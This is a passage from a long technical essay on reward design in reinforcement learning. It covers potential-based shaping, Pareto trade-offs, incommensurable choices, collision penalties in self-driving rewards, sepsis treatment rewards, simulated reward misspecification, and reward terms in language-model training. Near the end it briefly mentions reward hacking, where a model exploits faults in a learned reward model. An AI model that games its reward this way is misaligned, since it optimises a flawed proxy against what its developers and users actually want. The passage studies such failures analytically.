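Now suppose the designer adds a progress bonus to help the car learn. A full trip earns an extra 20, and a trip that crashes halfway earns 10. The table compares this bonus with a potential-based shaping term.

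| | Task reward | With progress bonus | With potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip completed | 100 | 120 | 70 |
| Trip never begun | 0 | 0 | −30 |
| Crash halfway | −1000 | −990 | −1030 |
| Indifference point | 1 crash in 11 trips | 1 crash in 9.25 trips | 1 crash in 11 trips |

With the bonus, setting off and staying parked have the same expected return when 120(1 − p) = 990p, which gives p = 120/1110, or one in 9.25. If the true crash rate is 10%, setting off has an expected return of −10 under the task reward and +9 with the bonus, so the car should stay parked under the first and drive under the second. The designer may have meant the bonus only as a hint to keep moving, but it reduces the penalty for a crash from the equivalent of 10 completed trips to 8.25. Withholding the bonus from trips that crash would barely help, because the extra 20 for completed trips would still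 put the break-even crash rate at one in 9.33.

The last column uses a potential of 30 at the start, 40 halfway and 50 just before arrival, with zero wherever a run ends. The car still earns 10 for driving the first half. If it then crashes, the potential drops from 40 to zero, so the last step subtracts 40 and the total shaping reward is −30. A completed trip earns 20 on the way and loses 50 at the end, which also totals −30. Staying parked gives −30 as well. Shaping changes the total reward for all three outcomes by the same amount, so the indifference point cannot change.

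Skalse and colleagues prove a converse for tasks with a single start state. Potential-based shaping is the only added reward that shifts the return of every possible run by the same amount, apart from changes to transitions that can never occur. Any other added term raises the return of some runs relative to others, though it may leave a particular indifference point unchanged.

Potential-based shaping leaves the trade-offs in the task reward unchanged. If the task reward makes one crash in 11 trips acceptable, and that is far too many, shaping won't correct it, and the car may learn to take that risk sooner.

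### Trade-offs that no weights select

Suppose three treatment plans benefit two patients by (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), and each patient's benefit is a separate objective. An option is *Pareto-optimal* if no alternative is better on one objective and at least as good on all the others. All three plans are Pareto-optimal, so they form the *Pareto front*.

No weighted sum selects the compromise plan, (4, 4). If the first patient's benefit has weight w and the second's has weight 1 − w, the plans (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) score 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. At least one of the first two scores is always 5 or more. Adjusting w therefore only switches the choice from one extreme plan to the other, at w = 0.5. If the compromise were (6, 6), any w between 0.4 and 0.6 would select it.

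Tossing a coin between the extreme plans gives each patient 5 on average, which is more than 4, so someone who cares only about averages loses nothing by ignoring (4, 4). But after the toss one patient gets 10 and the other gets nothing, so someone who wants both patients to benefit every time has reason to choose (4, 4).

Linear weights can recover the whole front when it is convex, meaning roughly that it bulges outwards with no dips. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) limits part of its analysis to linear weights for that reason. The point (4, 4) lies in a dip because it falls below the straight line from (10, 0) to (0, 10).

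Mannion and colleagues ran into this limit in Deep Sea Treasure, a standard test in which a submarine searches a grid for one of ten treasures. The more valuable treasures are farther away, so all ten are Pareto-optimal trade-offs between value and time. The nearest is worth 1 and takes one step to reach, and the farthest is worth 124 and takes 19. Agents trained with 100 different pairs of weights learned to reach only the nearest and farthest treasures.

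One of the missing treasures is worth 74 and takes 17 steps to reach. It beats the farthest treasure only if the penalty per step is above 25 units of treasure, and it beats the nearest only if the penalty is below about 4.6, so no penalty makes it the best choice. When Mannion and colleagues changed the treasure values to make the front convex, the same method found all ten treasures.

A designer can still use a single number to select the compromise by multiplying the objectives, another common rule that Mannion and colleagues mention. For the treatment plans, the products are 0, 0 and 16, so (4, 4) ranks highest. But rules like this are harder to use when benefits arrive over many steps, because an agent has to know which patient has received less so far to keep two patients' totals in balance.

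Vamplew and Foale (2026) examine agents that use a non-linear rule in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*. The best policy for such an agent depends on a record of earlier rewards as well as the current state. So, as the title indicates, the agent still needs to receive rewards after deployment, unlike an ordinary agent.

### Shaping each objective separately

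A designer can postpone choosing weights by giving the agent a vector of rewards, with one number per objective. Mannion and colleagues proved that potential-based shaping then leaves the Pareto front unchanged. If each objective has its own potential function, the shaping terms telescope and lower every policy's return on that objective by the same amount, the starting potential. For example, if shaping lowers the first patient's benefit by 3 and the second's by 1, the plans become (7, −1), (−3, 9) and (1, 3). The differences between plans on each objective are unchanged, so all three are still Pareto-optimal. The proof also covers shaping a scalarised combination, and it requires zero potential where a run ends, as with a single reward.

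Experiments in Deep Sea Treasure compared a potential that drew the submarine towards valuable treasures with one that drew it to a corner far from any treasure. The first sped up learning and the second slowed it down, but the agents ended with the same treasures as agents without shaping, two in the original version and all ten in the convex one. In the original version, the helpful potential led agents to some of the intermediate treasures early in training, but they later abandoned these because the extreme treasures still had the highest weighted sums.

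With several agents, shaping can affect the trade-off between objectives. Mannion and colleagues simulated a power station whose ten generators had to meet demand at low cost and with low emissions. Separate learning agents controlled nine of the generators. The weights on the objectives stayed the same, but one potential encouraged all the agents to run their generators at high power, while another encouraged some to run at high power and others at low power.

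In a test of 240,000 simulated hours, the high-power potential gave the lowest cost. The mixed potential cost 1.6% more but gave the lowest emissions, and the high-power potential's emissions were 1.9% higher. Both potentials gave lower cost and emissions than no shaping. Shaping can change which equilibrium the agents reach, as in Devlin and Kudenko's two-agent game. Mannion and colleagues suggest that designers could use this effect to build in a user's preferences. The effect also means that the weights in the reward function do not fully determine how such a system trades one objective for another.

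### Options that are neither better nor equal

The examples so far assume that a right trade-off exists and the designer only has to express it. Ropke (2026), in a dissertation on learning with several objectives, argues that real trade-offs rarely have a single right answer and that most methods avoid the issue by assuming one objective.

Wang uses a well-known case from Jean-Paul Sartre. A student had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying at home with his elderly mother, and he found neither option better. The *small-improvement test* suggests that the options were not equally good either. If they were, the slightest improvement to one would make it better than the other. But the student would probably still be torn if he learned that he could contribute slightly more to the fight than he had thought. Two options are *incommensurable* when neither is better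 and they are not equally good.

This is different from uncertainty about the consequences. Wang argues that the student's choice would be just as hard if he knew exactly how much he would contribute to the fight and how much his mother would suffer.

Incommensurability also differs from disagreement between people. Wang imagines a group of ethics experts who agree on every value at stake and are all certain that no single set of precise weights is correct. They may all regard the same two options as incommensurable. Conversely, two people can disagree about a choice that neither finds hard.

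Options that lack a common unit are not always incommensurable. Preventing a genocide and eating a piece of cake have no unit in common, but nobody finds it hard to choose between them. In Wang's example, a shopper may be exactly indifferent between three apples with four oranges and one apple with seven oranges. Incommensurability is thus a relation between options, not between the objectives used to judge them. Laitinen and Sahlgren, in *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices* (2022), instead use "incommensurability" for the lack of a common numerical measure, and call cases where neither option is better and the two are not equal "puzzle cases".

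### Why optimisers miss these cases

Wang argues that current AI agents cannot identify incommensurable options because their designers build them to optimise. The argument covers the two basic ways of optimising for several objectives.

A weighted sum gives every option a number, so any two options are either ranked or tied. In the treatment example, weights of 0.5 give (10, 0) and (0, 10) the same score of 5. If the first plan improves to (10.1, 0), its score rises to 5.05 and it ranks above the second. The tie therefore fails the small-improvement test. The same happens with any single-number reward, linear or not, because using one assumes the completeness axiom.

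A designer who treated close scores as a sign of a hard choice would also flag some easy choices. If two routes are identical except that one takes a second less, their scores would be nearly the same, although the faster route is plainly better.

The alternative is to list the Pareto-optimal options without ranking them, but this doesn't distinguish hard choices from easy choices or ties. The options (10, 0) and (0, 10) would both stay on the list after the small improvement, as incommensurable options should. But preventing a genocide and eating cake would also both be on the list, since the cake scores higher on pleasure. So would the two baskets of fruit between which the shopper is indifferent.

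Wang also rejects measuring how evenly an agent's policy spreads probability over the options. A 50/50 split could mean the options are incommensurable, but it could just as well mean they are equally good or the agent has too little information.

Wang sees three consequences for AI agents meant to act on human values. First, if people's values have no fixed exchange rates, no precise weights can represent them correctly. Second, people may hesitate to trust an agent that never finds a choice hard, as they would distrust a student who abandoned his mother without a second thought. Third, a program that infers rewards from people's choices can misinterpret them. Someone who picks Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday may prefer Lisbon, may have picked at random because neither was better, or may have come to prefer it after reflection. The recorded choice is the same in each case, but a program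 that assumes choices show preferences will assign Lisbon a higher value.

The argument applies only to agents that optimise in these two ways, and Wang sketches another design that might recognise a hard choice. An agent that recognised one would still have to resolve it, which Wang calls the Resolution Problem. A person can do this by reconsidering what matters to them, but current agents cannot revise their own objectives in a comparable way. Wang doubts whether anyone should want them to, since an agent that can change its objectives might change them for the worse.

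### Parity

According to Laitinen and Sahlgren, the philosopher Ruth Chang holds instead that the options in a hard choice are comparable. She adds a fourth relation, *parity*, to "better", "worse" and "equal". When two options are on a par, neither is better, and a small improvement to one would not make it better than the other, but a large improvement would.

Chang argues that a composer and a sculptor can be compared in creativity. She imagines a terrible composer called Talentlessi, and Michelangelo was clearly more creative than him. Neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems to have been more creative than the other, but the reason can't simply be that one was a composer and the other a sculptor.

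Parity, unlike equality, is not transitive. Suppose Michelangelo is on a par with Mozart, and Mozart is on a par with a slightly more creative Michelangelo. The two Michelangelos are not on a par with each other, because the second is better by definition. A reward function therefore cannot represent parity by giving options equal rewards, since two numbers that equal a third also equal each other.

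Laitinen and Sahlgren conclude that parity would be a problem for machines designed to track value. Designers would need training data on pairs of options instead of scores for single options, which would make the data far more complex. Not everyone accepts parity as a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal. Laitinen and Sahlgren also describe the view of John Broome, who compares Stonehenge with a range of churches from the least to the most impressive. In a zone somewhere in the middle of that range, it is indeterminate whether Stonehenge or the church is more impressive. On either view, the designer has no precise exchange rate for deciding which option in that zone should score higher.

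Chang and Wang also disagree about what a machine should do when its options are on a par. According to Wang, Chang holds that arbitrary selection is never intrinsically permissible in such cases, so the machine should stop and wait for a human. Wang thinks a coin toss is acceptable for choosing between Lisbon and Barcelona, and that stopping is often impractical.

### Choices that cannot wait

A car has to follow some trajectory at every moment, whether or not one is best. Wang partly accepts the argument that incommensurability therefore makes no practical difference. A car that handed every hard choice to its passenger would defeat its purpose and could be dangerous. People have also long relied on ordinary computer programs that cannot recognise hard choices, although those programs had narrower tasks and closer supervision.

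But having to choose does not make the chosen option better. If Sartre's student had tossed a coin and joined the fight, he would have picked an option without preferring it. Similarly, a fixed weight can be a sensible way to settle hard choices quickly and consistently without measuring what the two goods are worth, and another weight might have been just as defensible.

Only individual decisions need to be made quickly. Designers choose the weights beforehand, when they usually have time to deliberate. In the liver study that Wang describes, researchers simulated hundreds of allocation rules and plotted the results for total deaths, regional differences in access, transport distance and how sick the recipients were. They identified the rules that were worse than some alternative and left the choice among the rest to policymakers. Once policymakers pick a rule, it ranks patients automatically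 whenever a liver becomes available.

### Hardness as ignorance

Some philosophers hold that hard choices are hard only because people don't know enough. On this view, called *epistemicism*, one of the student's options was better, or they were exactly equal, but he could not tell which. Wang calls this a minority position and rejects it without arguing against it.

Sartre's example is also consistent with epistemicism. The student could know every consequence of each option and still not know how much those consequences matter. An epistemicist can say that the correct exchange rate between loyalty to a parent and resistance to the Nazis exists but nobody knows it. Epistemicists can explain the small-improvement test the same way, because someone who is very unsure which option is better will still be unsure after one of them improves slightly.

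If a correct weight exists, the designer can assign probabilities to the candidates and gather evidence about them. Suppose 0.4 and 0.6 are equally likely to be the right value of w for the treatment plans. Averaging the scores then gives the same result as w = 0.5, so the extreme plans tie, and a small improvement to either one would make it the better choice. If both weights are permissible and neither is the correct one, there is nothing to estimate, and the designer has no special reason to use the average, 0.5. Neither view justifies a single weight that an engineer picked because the car drove well in tests with it.

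### Is one number enough?

Silver, Singh and colleagues give a broader reply in *Reward is enough* (2021), proposing that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. A squirrel that minimises hunger, for example, needs perception to find nuts, memory to recover them and social skill to hide them from rivals. They also say that a single number can represent many kinds of goals, including weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. They regard methods for several objectives as solutions to special cases.

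In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply that a single reward is the special case, since it is a vector with one component. Their main formal objection is that no linear weights can select options in the dips of a Pareto front. They are right, as (4, 4) shows, but the objection applies only to weighted sums. Multiplying the patients' benefits also produces a single number, and maximizing that number selects the compromise.

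Their other formal example is a *lexicographic ordering*, such as "choose the safest option, and use speed only to break ties". For a fixed, finite set of policies, a large enough weight on safety gives the same choice. But if differences in safety can be arbitrarily small, no weight is large enough, because some gain in speed will always outweigh some small loss of safety. This objection applies to single-number scores in general, and it matters to anyone who thinks no gain in speed can justify a loss of safety.

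Vamplew and colleagues also cite evidence from biology. Pain needs an immediate response, while hunger can wait for hours or days, and the brain values food more when the animal is hungry. They conclude that no single reward could account for this. This evidence seems weaker, because a single reward can depend on the state. If the agent's state includes its hunger, a designer can make food worth more when the agent is hungry.

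Their practical arguments are stronger. If the delivery robot learns about delay and scratches separately, its owner can raise the penalty for a scratch from 20 minutes of delay to 60, and the robot can re-score the policies it already knows. A robot that has learned only the sum cannot separate the two. Separate rewards also make mistakes easier to diagnose, because people can see which objective the agent gave up and what a different trade-off would have produced. In related work, Vamplew, Foale and colleagues extend this approach to tasks with one reward by separating the environment's reward from a function that defines its usefulness to the user.

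The two sides are partly answering different questions. Silver and colleagues mainly ask where abilities come from, and they suggest that many different rewards could produce similar intelligence. Even if they are right, that would not show that any particular reward captures what people want. A robot could develop excellent perception and planning whether a scratch counts as much as 20 minutes or 20 seconds in its reward.

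Vector rewards do not remove the problem of incommensurable options either. The agent that Vamplew and colleagues propose keeps its objectives separate while it learns, but it still needs a rule, such as a utility function, to choose between the resulting policies. If that function gives every policy a single number, it ranks every pair, just as a weighted sum does. The proposed agent would also defer to people when it is too uncertain about which trade-off they want. That would help in unfamiliar situations, but an agent can be certain about people's values and still face options that those values do not rank.

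## Trade-offs found in reward functions for driving, medicine and public health

Most of the exchange rates in the last section came from invented examples. Published reward functions contain them too, and a reader can often work them out from the weights.

### Hints and goals in driving rewards

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, a 2021 survey by W. Bradley Knox and colleagues, covers 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars, including every one they could find at leading robotics and machine learning venues. For ten papers, the researchers worked out the full reward function, usually with help from the people who wrote it. The survey proposes eight checks for flaws in a reward function, and the first three deal most directly with trade-offs.

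The first check is for unsafe shaping, meaning terms that reward a way of driving instead of an outcome and have no good argument that they do no harm. Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 papers used shaping and thought 2 more arguably did. Some rewards penalised cars for changing lanes, straying from the lane centre or having the turn signal on, and others gave a bonus for overtaking. A penalty for changing lanes could make a car less likely to move away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

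One of the two unclear cases was a reward for keeping to the right when the lane was free. Some US states require this by law, so the term could be a hint in one state and part of the goal in another.

The survey studied ten papers in detail, including eight of the 13 that used shaping. None of the eight separated the shaping terms from the task reward or discussed policy invariance, and only two acknowledged using shaping. Most also evaluated their cars by measures other than the return. This makes it hard to tell whether a car crashed because it had learned badly or because the reward encouraged the behavior that led to the crash.

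### Crashing or staying parked

The second check is whether the reward function ranks two runs as nearly everyone would. Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. They could estimate both returns for nine papers. In seven, the run with the crash had the higher return, although one of the seven was about a racing game, where real safety standards don't apply.

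One of the seven was the paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. Its reward gives 1 for each metre of progress. By the survey's account, it subtracts 0.00002 for wrecking the car completely, which the car regains by moving forward a fiftieth of a millimetre. It subtracts 2 for swerving fully into the other lane. On a one-kilometre route, crashing halfway returns about 501, compared with 0 for staying parked. Another paper's reward subtracts 10 for a collision but gives up to 5 for every tenth of a second at the ideal speed, so about a fifth of a second at that speed offsets a collision.

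Under these rewards, a skilled driver does better by finishing the trip, which returns 1,003 in the CARLA example, than by crashing, because a crash ends the run and the car loses the rest of the progress reward. But if the car can't drive safely, or the road is too dangerous for any driver, the car should stay parked. The reward instead makes setting off the better choice, even if a crash halfway is certain.

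### Kilometres per collision

The third check converts indifference points, the break-even crash rates from the last section, into kilometres driven per collision. Only the two papers that passed the second check have such a point.

The first reward, for crossing an intersection, gives 1 for arriving, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every 0.2 seconds. A successful crossing returns 0.8, waiting until time runs out returns −1, and a crash halfway returns −10.1. Setting off therefore has a higher expected return than waiting unless the car crashes on more than about one trip in six. Each trip is about 20 metres, so the break-even rate is one collision every 0.11 km. With the second reward, which is for driving through a crowd, it is one every 1.02 km.

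Knox and colleagues compared these figures with police-reported crashes in the United States, including a rough estimate of one collision per 2,000 km for drunk drivers aged 16 and 17. The survey's assumption that alcohol makes a crash 37 times as likely implies about 75,000 km per collision for drivers of that age in general. A car could crash 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenagers and still be approved under even the more cautious of the two rewards.

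All seven papers whose reward functions ranked the crash above staying parked used shaping, and these two papers did not. This fits the last section's example, where a progress bonus raised the crash rate the car would accept, although nine papers are too few to establish a pattern. Removing the shaping terms would not be enough, because the crash rates in the two papers without them come from the task reward itself.

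The figures depend heavily on the return assigned to staying parked. In the crowd example, the survey set this at −120, the sum of two minutes of time penalties. If staying parked returned 0 instead, the car should never set off, because even a successful trip returns about −31. The figures describe the risk that is acceptable under a reward function, not how often any trained car crashed.

One argument for small collision penalties is that a large one may teach an untrained agent never to move, so it never learns to drive. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start from a better policy, or use a low penalty as a temporary learning aid and raise it as the agent improves until it matches the intended objective.

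The surveyed papers gave little justification for their weights. All eight teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had tuned the reward by trial and error. One way to justify a weight would be to express every outcome in money, which would let people see the values used, even if they disputed them. For example, the US Department of Transportation used a value of $11.6 million per statistical life in 2020 when weighing small reductions in the risk of death against their cost.

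### Driving rewards since the survey

The surveyed papers appeared between 2017 and 2020. Research systems have improved since then, but some newer rewards would still fail the same checks. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) gives simulated drivers 1 for reaching their goal and −0.75 for each collision, and lets them continue after a crash. A driver that hits one car and then arrives gets 0.25, which is more than the 0 it would get for never moving. Both terms measure outcomes, so they are goals rather than hints, but they penalize a collision no more strictly, relative to the reward for arriving, than the earlier rewards did.

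*Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives a reward of 25 for success, −10 for hitting another vehicle and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. Leaving the road carries the same penalty as hitting a pedestrian. If these were the only rewards and staying parked earned 0, the car should set off unless it would hit a pedestrian on more than 62.5% of trips. However, the title describes the method as safe reinforcement learning, which usually puts a separate limit on risk, so this calculation may not describe how the whole system behaves. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives 100 for arrival and −50 for a collision. By the same calculation, the car should set off unless it would crash on more than two trips in three.

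Other designs are stricter. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) scores driving in stretches of 3.2 seconds. If the car collides or leaves the drivable area by more than half a metre, the whole stretch scores −5, regardless of progress, so a crash can't score higher than standing still within that stretch. Slow or uncomfortable driving scales down the reward for progress rather than subtracting from it, so these penalties can't outweigh the progress. Training also ignores any reward after the car collides or leaves the area, so later progress can't make up for it. Because the −5 penalty is finite, however, enough extra progress can still outweigh a small risk of a crash.

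*An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) justifies its large collision penalty on the grounds that avoiding collisions should dominate every other objective during learning, but this does not establish how large the penalty has to be. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) randomizes the reward weights to create varied traffic, in which some simulated drivers avoid collisions at all costs and others largely ignore them. A low weight on collisions in this setup does not indicate how much a crash should matter.

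Changing the reward can make driving safer. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) reports collision rates of 42.5% with a simpler reward and 35.5% with one that takes more account of risk, though neither rate would be tolerable on a road. Both rates come from simulated traffic at a density of 0.5, the lighter of two settings.

Hints also remain common. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which covers work in the CARLA simulator, lists penalties for braking and jerky steering, both meant for comfort, and a small bonus for every moment without a collision. A car could also collect that bonus by staying parked. In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) write that even experts still commonly design rewards by trial and error.

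These are individual papers, not a new survey, so they can't show how typical such weights are today. They also can't show which weights companies use in cars on public roads, where separate safety software may override a learned policy.

### Survival and its stand-ins in sepsis treatment

Sepsis is a severe infection that causes organ failure. Besides antibiotics, doctors give intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), but they don't generally agree on the best doses. Researchers have used hospital records to train programs that recommend doses.

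The most direct reward is survival. The developers of one such program, the AI Clinician, used 90-day survival and defended the choice in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). Critics had wanted more attention to short-term goals such as avoiding low blood pressure. The developers replied that survival is what matters to patients, and cited evidence that treatments aimed at blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels can worsen long-term survival.

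Survival is a sparse reward because it is given only once per patient. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) notes that sparse rewards are simpler and harder to get wrong, but programs need more data to learn from them. Estimates of how well a new policy would perform also become noisier.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017) trained a program on 17,898 patients' records, divided into four-hour periods. The program receives a reward of 15 if the patient survives and −15 if the patient dies. It also receives rewards during treatment based on the SOFA score, which grades the failure of six organ systems on a total scale from 0 to 24, and on lactate, which builds up when tissues lack oxygen.

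| Change over four hours | Reward |
|---|---|
| SOFA score stays the same, above zero | −0.025 |
| SOFA score rises by 1 | −0.125 |
| Lactate rises by 1 unit | −1.52 |
| Lactate rises by 4 units | −2.00 |

A fall in either measure raises the reward by as much as an equal rise lowers it. A one-unit change in lactate counts as much as a change of about 12 points in the SOFA score. Going from no organ failure to the highest possible score lowers the reward by 3 in total, about the same as two successive one-unit rises in lactate.

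Raghu and colleagues chose these weights after trying several combinations, and they wanted the added rewards to be too small to outweigh the reward for survival. For the same reason, they capped the lactate term at 2 by passing the change in lactate through the tanh function, which levels off. This reasoning justifies limiting the size of the terms, but not how much lactate counts relative to organ failure.

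The cap also lets the program gain reward from a cycle that returns lactate to its starting level. Suppose a patient's lactate rises by 4 units in one period and then falls by 1 unit in each of the next four. The rise subtracts 2.00 from the reward and the four falls add 6.09, for a net gain of 4.09, ignoring discounting. Since the rewards for survival and death differ by 30, this gain is worth as much as lowering the risk of death by almost 14 percentage points. If lactate stays level, this term adds nothing. The drugs may not be able to produce such a cycle, and Raghu and colleagues do not report that their program learned to, but a potential-based term could not have created the incentive.

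### Whether the added terms are goals

Researchers have used the same terms for different purposes. Raghu and colleagues present them as indicators of the patient's overall health. *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making* (2024) copies their weights but says that the objective is survival and the added terms stabilise training. If the terms are learning aids, the designer would want them to leave the best policy unchanged, but the formula doesn't guarantee this. The SOFA changes would cancel over a patient's stay, apart from the effects of the missing discount factor and the final score, but the lactate changes do not cancel, as the loop shows.

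*Improving Sepsis Treatment Strategies by Combining Deep and Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) comes closer to potential-based shaping. It rewards each fall in the patient's predicted log-odds of death. Without discounting, these changes add up to the difference between the first and last predictions. But the prediction stands in for survival, so any error in it becomes part of the objective.

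The weights also vary from paper to paper. *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) keeps the lactate weight but raises the penalty for each extra SOFA point from 0.125 to 1, so one unit of lactate counts as much as 1.5 points of organ failure instead of 12. Its weights were also chosen by experiment. In *medDreamer* (2025), clinicians set them, which at least brings in medical judgment. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?* (2020) treats the weights on different long-term outcomes as subjective priorities and varies them to test how the learned policy responds.

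The SOFA score has its own problems as a reward. *TECM* (2025) points out that the score gives platelet counts of 102 and 149 the same grade but gives 99 a worse one, and proposes a smoothed version. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the cardiovascular part of the score depends on the vasopressor dose. A higher dose can thus raise the score even if the patient is no sicker, so a program could improve its reward by withholding the drug, even with a smoothed score.

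Some conflicts would remain even with a better measure. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) suggests that preventing further organ damage and preventing death may be competing objectives for some patients. Choosing a weight between them then requires a view about what a patient should be willing to risk.

### Vasopressin and the price of a death

One of the largest recent studies is *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, by Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025). It used records of 14,453 patients from 232 hospitals to train a program to recommend when doctors should add vasopressin for patients already receiving norepinephrine, another vasopressor. The program recommended vasopressin more often than doctors had given it.

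Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026) examine the study in *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians. They report that the reward subtracted 20 for a death and added 1 for each reduction in the norepinephrine dose. They find this clinically intuitive but note that nobody calibrated the numbers against data. The small rewards can also add up over a patient's stay, so that 20 dose reductions cancel the penalty for death and any more outweigh it. The original study tested other weights, but its equal-weight version made mortality count for even less. Murray and colleagues recommend a test in which the small rewards can never add up to more than the penalty for death.

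According to Murray and colleagues, trials show that vasopressin and similar drugs reduce the need for drugs such as norepinephrine, but the evidence that they save lives is of low certainty. The dose reward is therefore especially important for vasopressin, because it rewards the program for the drug's best-established effect whether or not the patient benefits in the end. This could be one reason the program recommends vasopressin so often, but testing this would require a comparison with a survival-only reward.

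The study reports its headline result in deaths rather than reward, projecting that following the program would lower the odds of death by 19%. This estimate comes from past records, so unmeasured differences between patients could account for it. Murray and colleagues point out that trials of the drug found a smaller and uncertain effect, and that the study did not try the program on new patients. The study therefore can't show what would happen if doctors followed the program's advice.

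### Wrong weights and missing concerns in a simulated pandemic

Driving and sepsis researchers have no agreed true reward to compare with a flawed one. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) avoided this problem by defining a true reward for each of four simulated tasks, then training agents on nine deliberately flawed proxies. Some proxies gave the right concerns the wrong weights, and others measured a concern badly or left it out. The proxies replaced the true reward during training rather than supplementing it to help agents learn.

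One task simulates COVID-19 in a population modelled on Austin, Texas. Each day the agent sees test results and decides whether to tighten, relax or keep the current social distancing rules, which have five levels. The true reward combines public health, the economy and political cost.

As Pan and colleagues trained larger models, the true reward fell under a proxy that left out political cost, but not under one that gave too little weight to health, though the latter might seem the most dangerous mistake. Without political cost in the proxy, larger models learned to impose restrictions earlier than small ones did, which kept both intensive care use and the average level of restrictions low. But the rules were strict when the public could see few signs of infection, which Pan and colleagues argue could provoke unrest.

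Whether the larger models did worse depends on one's values. They did well on health and the economy, and their true reward fell only because Pan and colleagues also counted political cost. An official who gave little weight to unpopularity could call the same policy an improvement. The experiment shows what happens when a reward omits something its designer cares about, but it does not settle how much a government should care about political cost.

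The same is true of a task where the agent gives insulin to a simulated patient with diabetes. The proxy measured health risk, while the true reward measured the patient's expected costs, which matter more to someone with little money. Larger models reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. At the study's prices of $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, the extra insulin saves money only if it prevents at least one visit for every 4,200 units or so. It prevented fewer than that, so the treatment scored worse on the true reward. A patient who could easily afford the insulin might still prefer the treatment.

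In a traffic task, wrong weights alone caused harm. When the proxy penalized lane changes too lightly, larger models scored higher on the proxy but suddenly lower on the true reward. In an Atari game, a proxy that penalized jerky movement too lightly seemed harmless as models grew, but long training eventually lowered the true reward. A weight can therefore seem acceptable in a test with a small model or a short run and still cause harm with a larger model or longer training.

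Pan and colleagues classify only one of the four proxies with wrong weights as harmful, the one for lane changes. They chose the proxies themselves, so their results can't show how often real designers make such mistakes. The pandemic agent was also tested only in simulation, which might not predict how a real population would react.

### When a language model writes the weight

Many public health programmes have limited staff time, so helping one group takes help away from another. An official could now describe a priority in ordinary words and have a language model write the reward function, which requires the model to turn those words into a number.

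Suppose a health programme has 1,000 mothers enrolled, and its workers can phone 100 of them each week to keep them from dropping out. A call makes an urban mother 30 percentage points more likely to stay and a rural mother 22 points more likely. If all mothers are weighted equally, urban mothers get the calls. The official asks for "some priority" for rural mothers, and the language model has to set how much more weight a rural mother gets.

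| Weight on a rural mother | Value of calling an urban mother | Value of calling a rural mother | Who gets the calls | Extra mothers who stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.22 | urban | 30 |
| 1.2 | 0.30 | 0.264 | urban | 30 |
| 1.5 | 0.30 | 0.33 | rural | 22 |

Weights of 1.2 and 1.5 both fit the official's request, but 1.2 changes nothing, while 1.5 moves all 100 calls to rural mothers and means that eight fewer mothers stay. The switch happens at about 1.36, a number the official never saw. The extra weight is part of the goal, not a learning aid. To split the calls between the groups, the official would need a different kind of rule, such as a minimum number of calls for rural mothers.

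## Added reward terms in the training of language models

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models, usually with a reward that has several parts. A model may gain reward for a correct answer, lose some for a long one, and lose more for writing too differently from how it wrote before this stage of training.

### Where the reward comes from

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes how this fits the standard framework. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and a run is one complete answer. Nearly all training programs set γ to 1, and they typically give no reward until the answer is finished.

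Without discounting (γ = 1), only an answer's total reward counts, so an added term doesn't change how answers rank if it adds the same total to every possible answer to a given prompt. A potential-based term does this when every finished answer has a potential of zero.

The final reward has two main sources. In mathematics and programming, a program can often check the answer, for example by comparing it with the known solution or running tests on the code. For most other requests there is no such check, so developers use *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, describe the usual steps. Developers first train the model to imitate good answers. They then show people pairs of answers, record which one they prefer, and train a reward model to predict these choices. Finally, they use the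 reward model's score as the reward. The prediction normally follows the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. A gap of 1 means the model predicts that 73% of raters will prefer the higher-scoring answer, and a gap of 2.2 means 90%.

If the developer wants only correct answers, a check on the final answer can serve as the task reward R. A reward model's score is a proxy for what raters want, so adding a potential-based term to it would preserve its faults. Exploiting such faults during training is called *reward hacking*.

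### Terms that developers add

Papers on language models use "reward shaping" for almost any change to the reward. Yang and colleagues list reward terms for length, format, style, grammar and progress through a solution. Only the hints in the table count as shaping in the strict sense.

| Term | Hint or objective? | Does an invariance result apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for drifting from the starting model | A safeguard against errors in the score | No, it changes the best policy on purpose |
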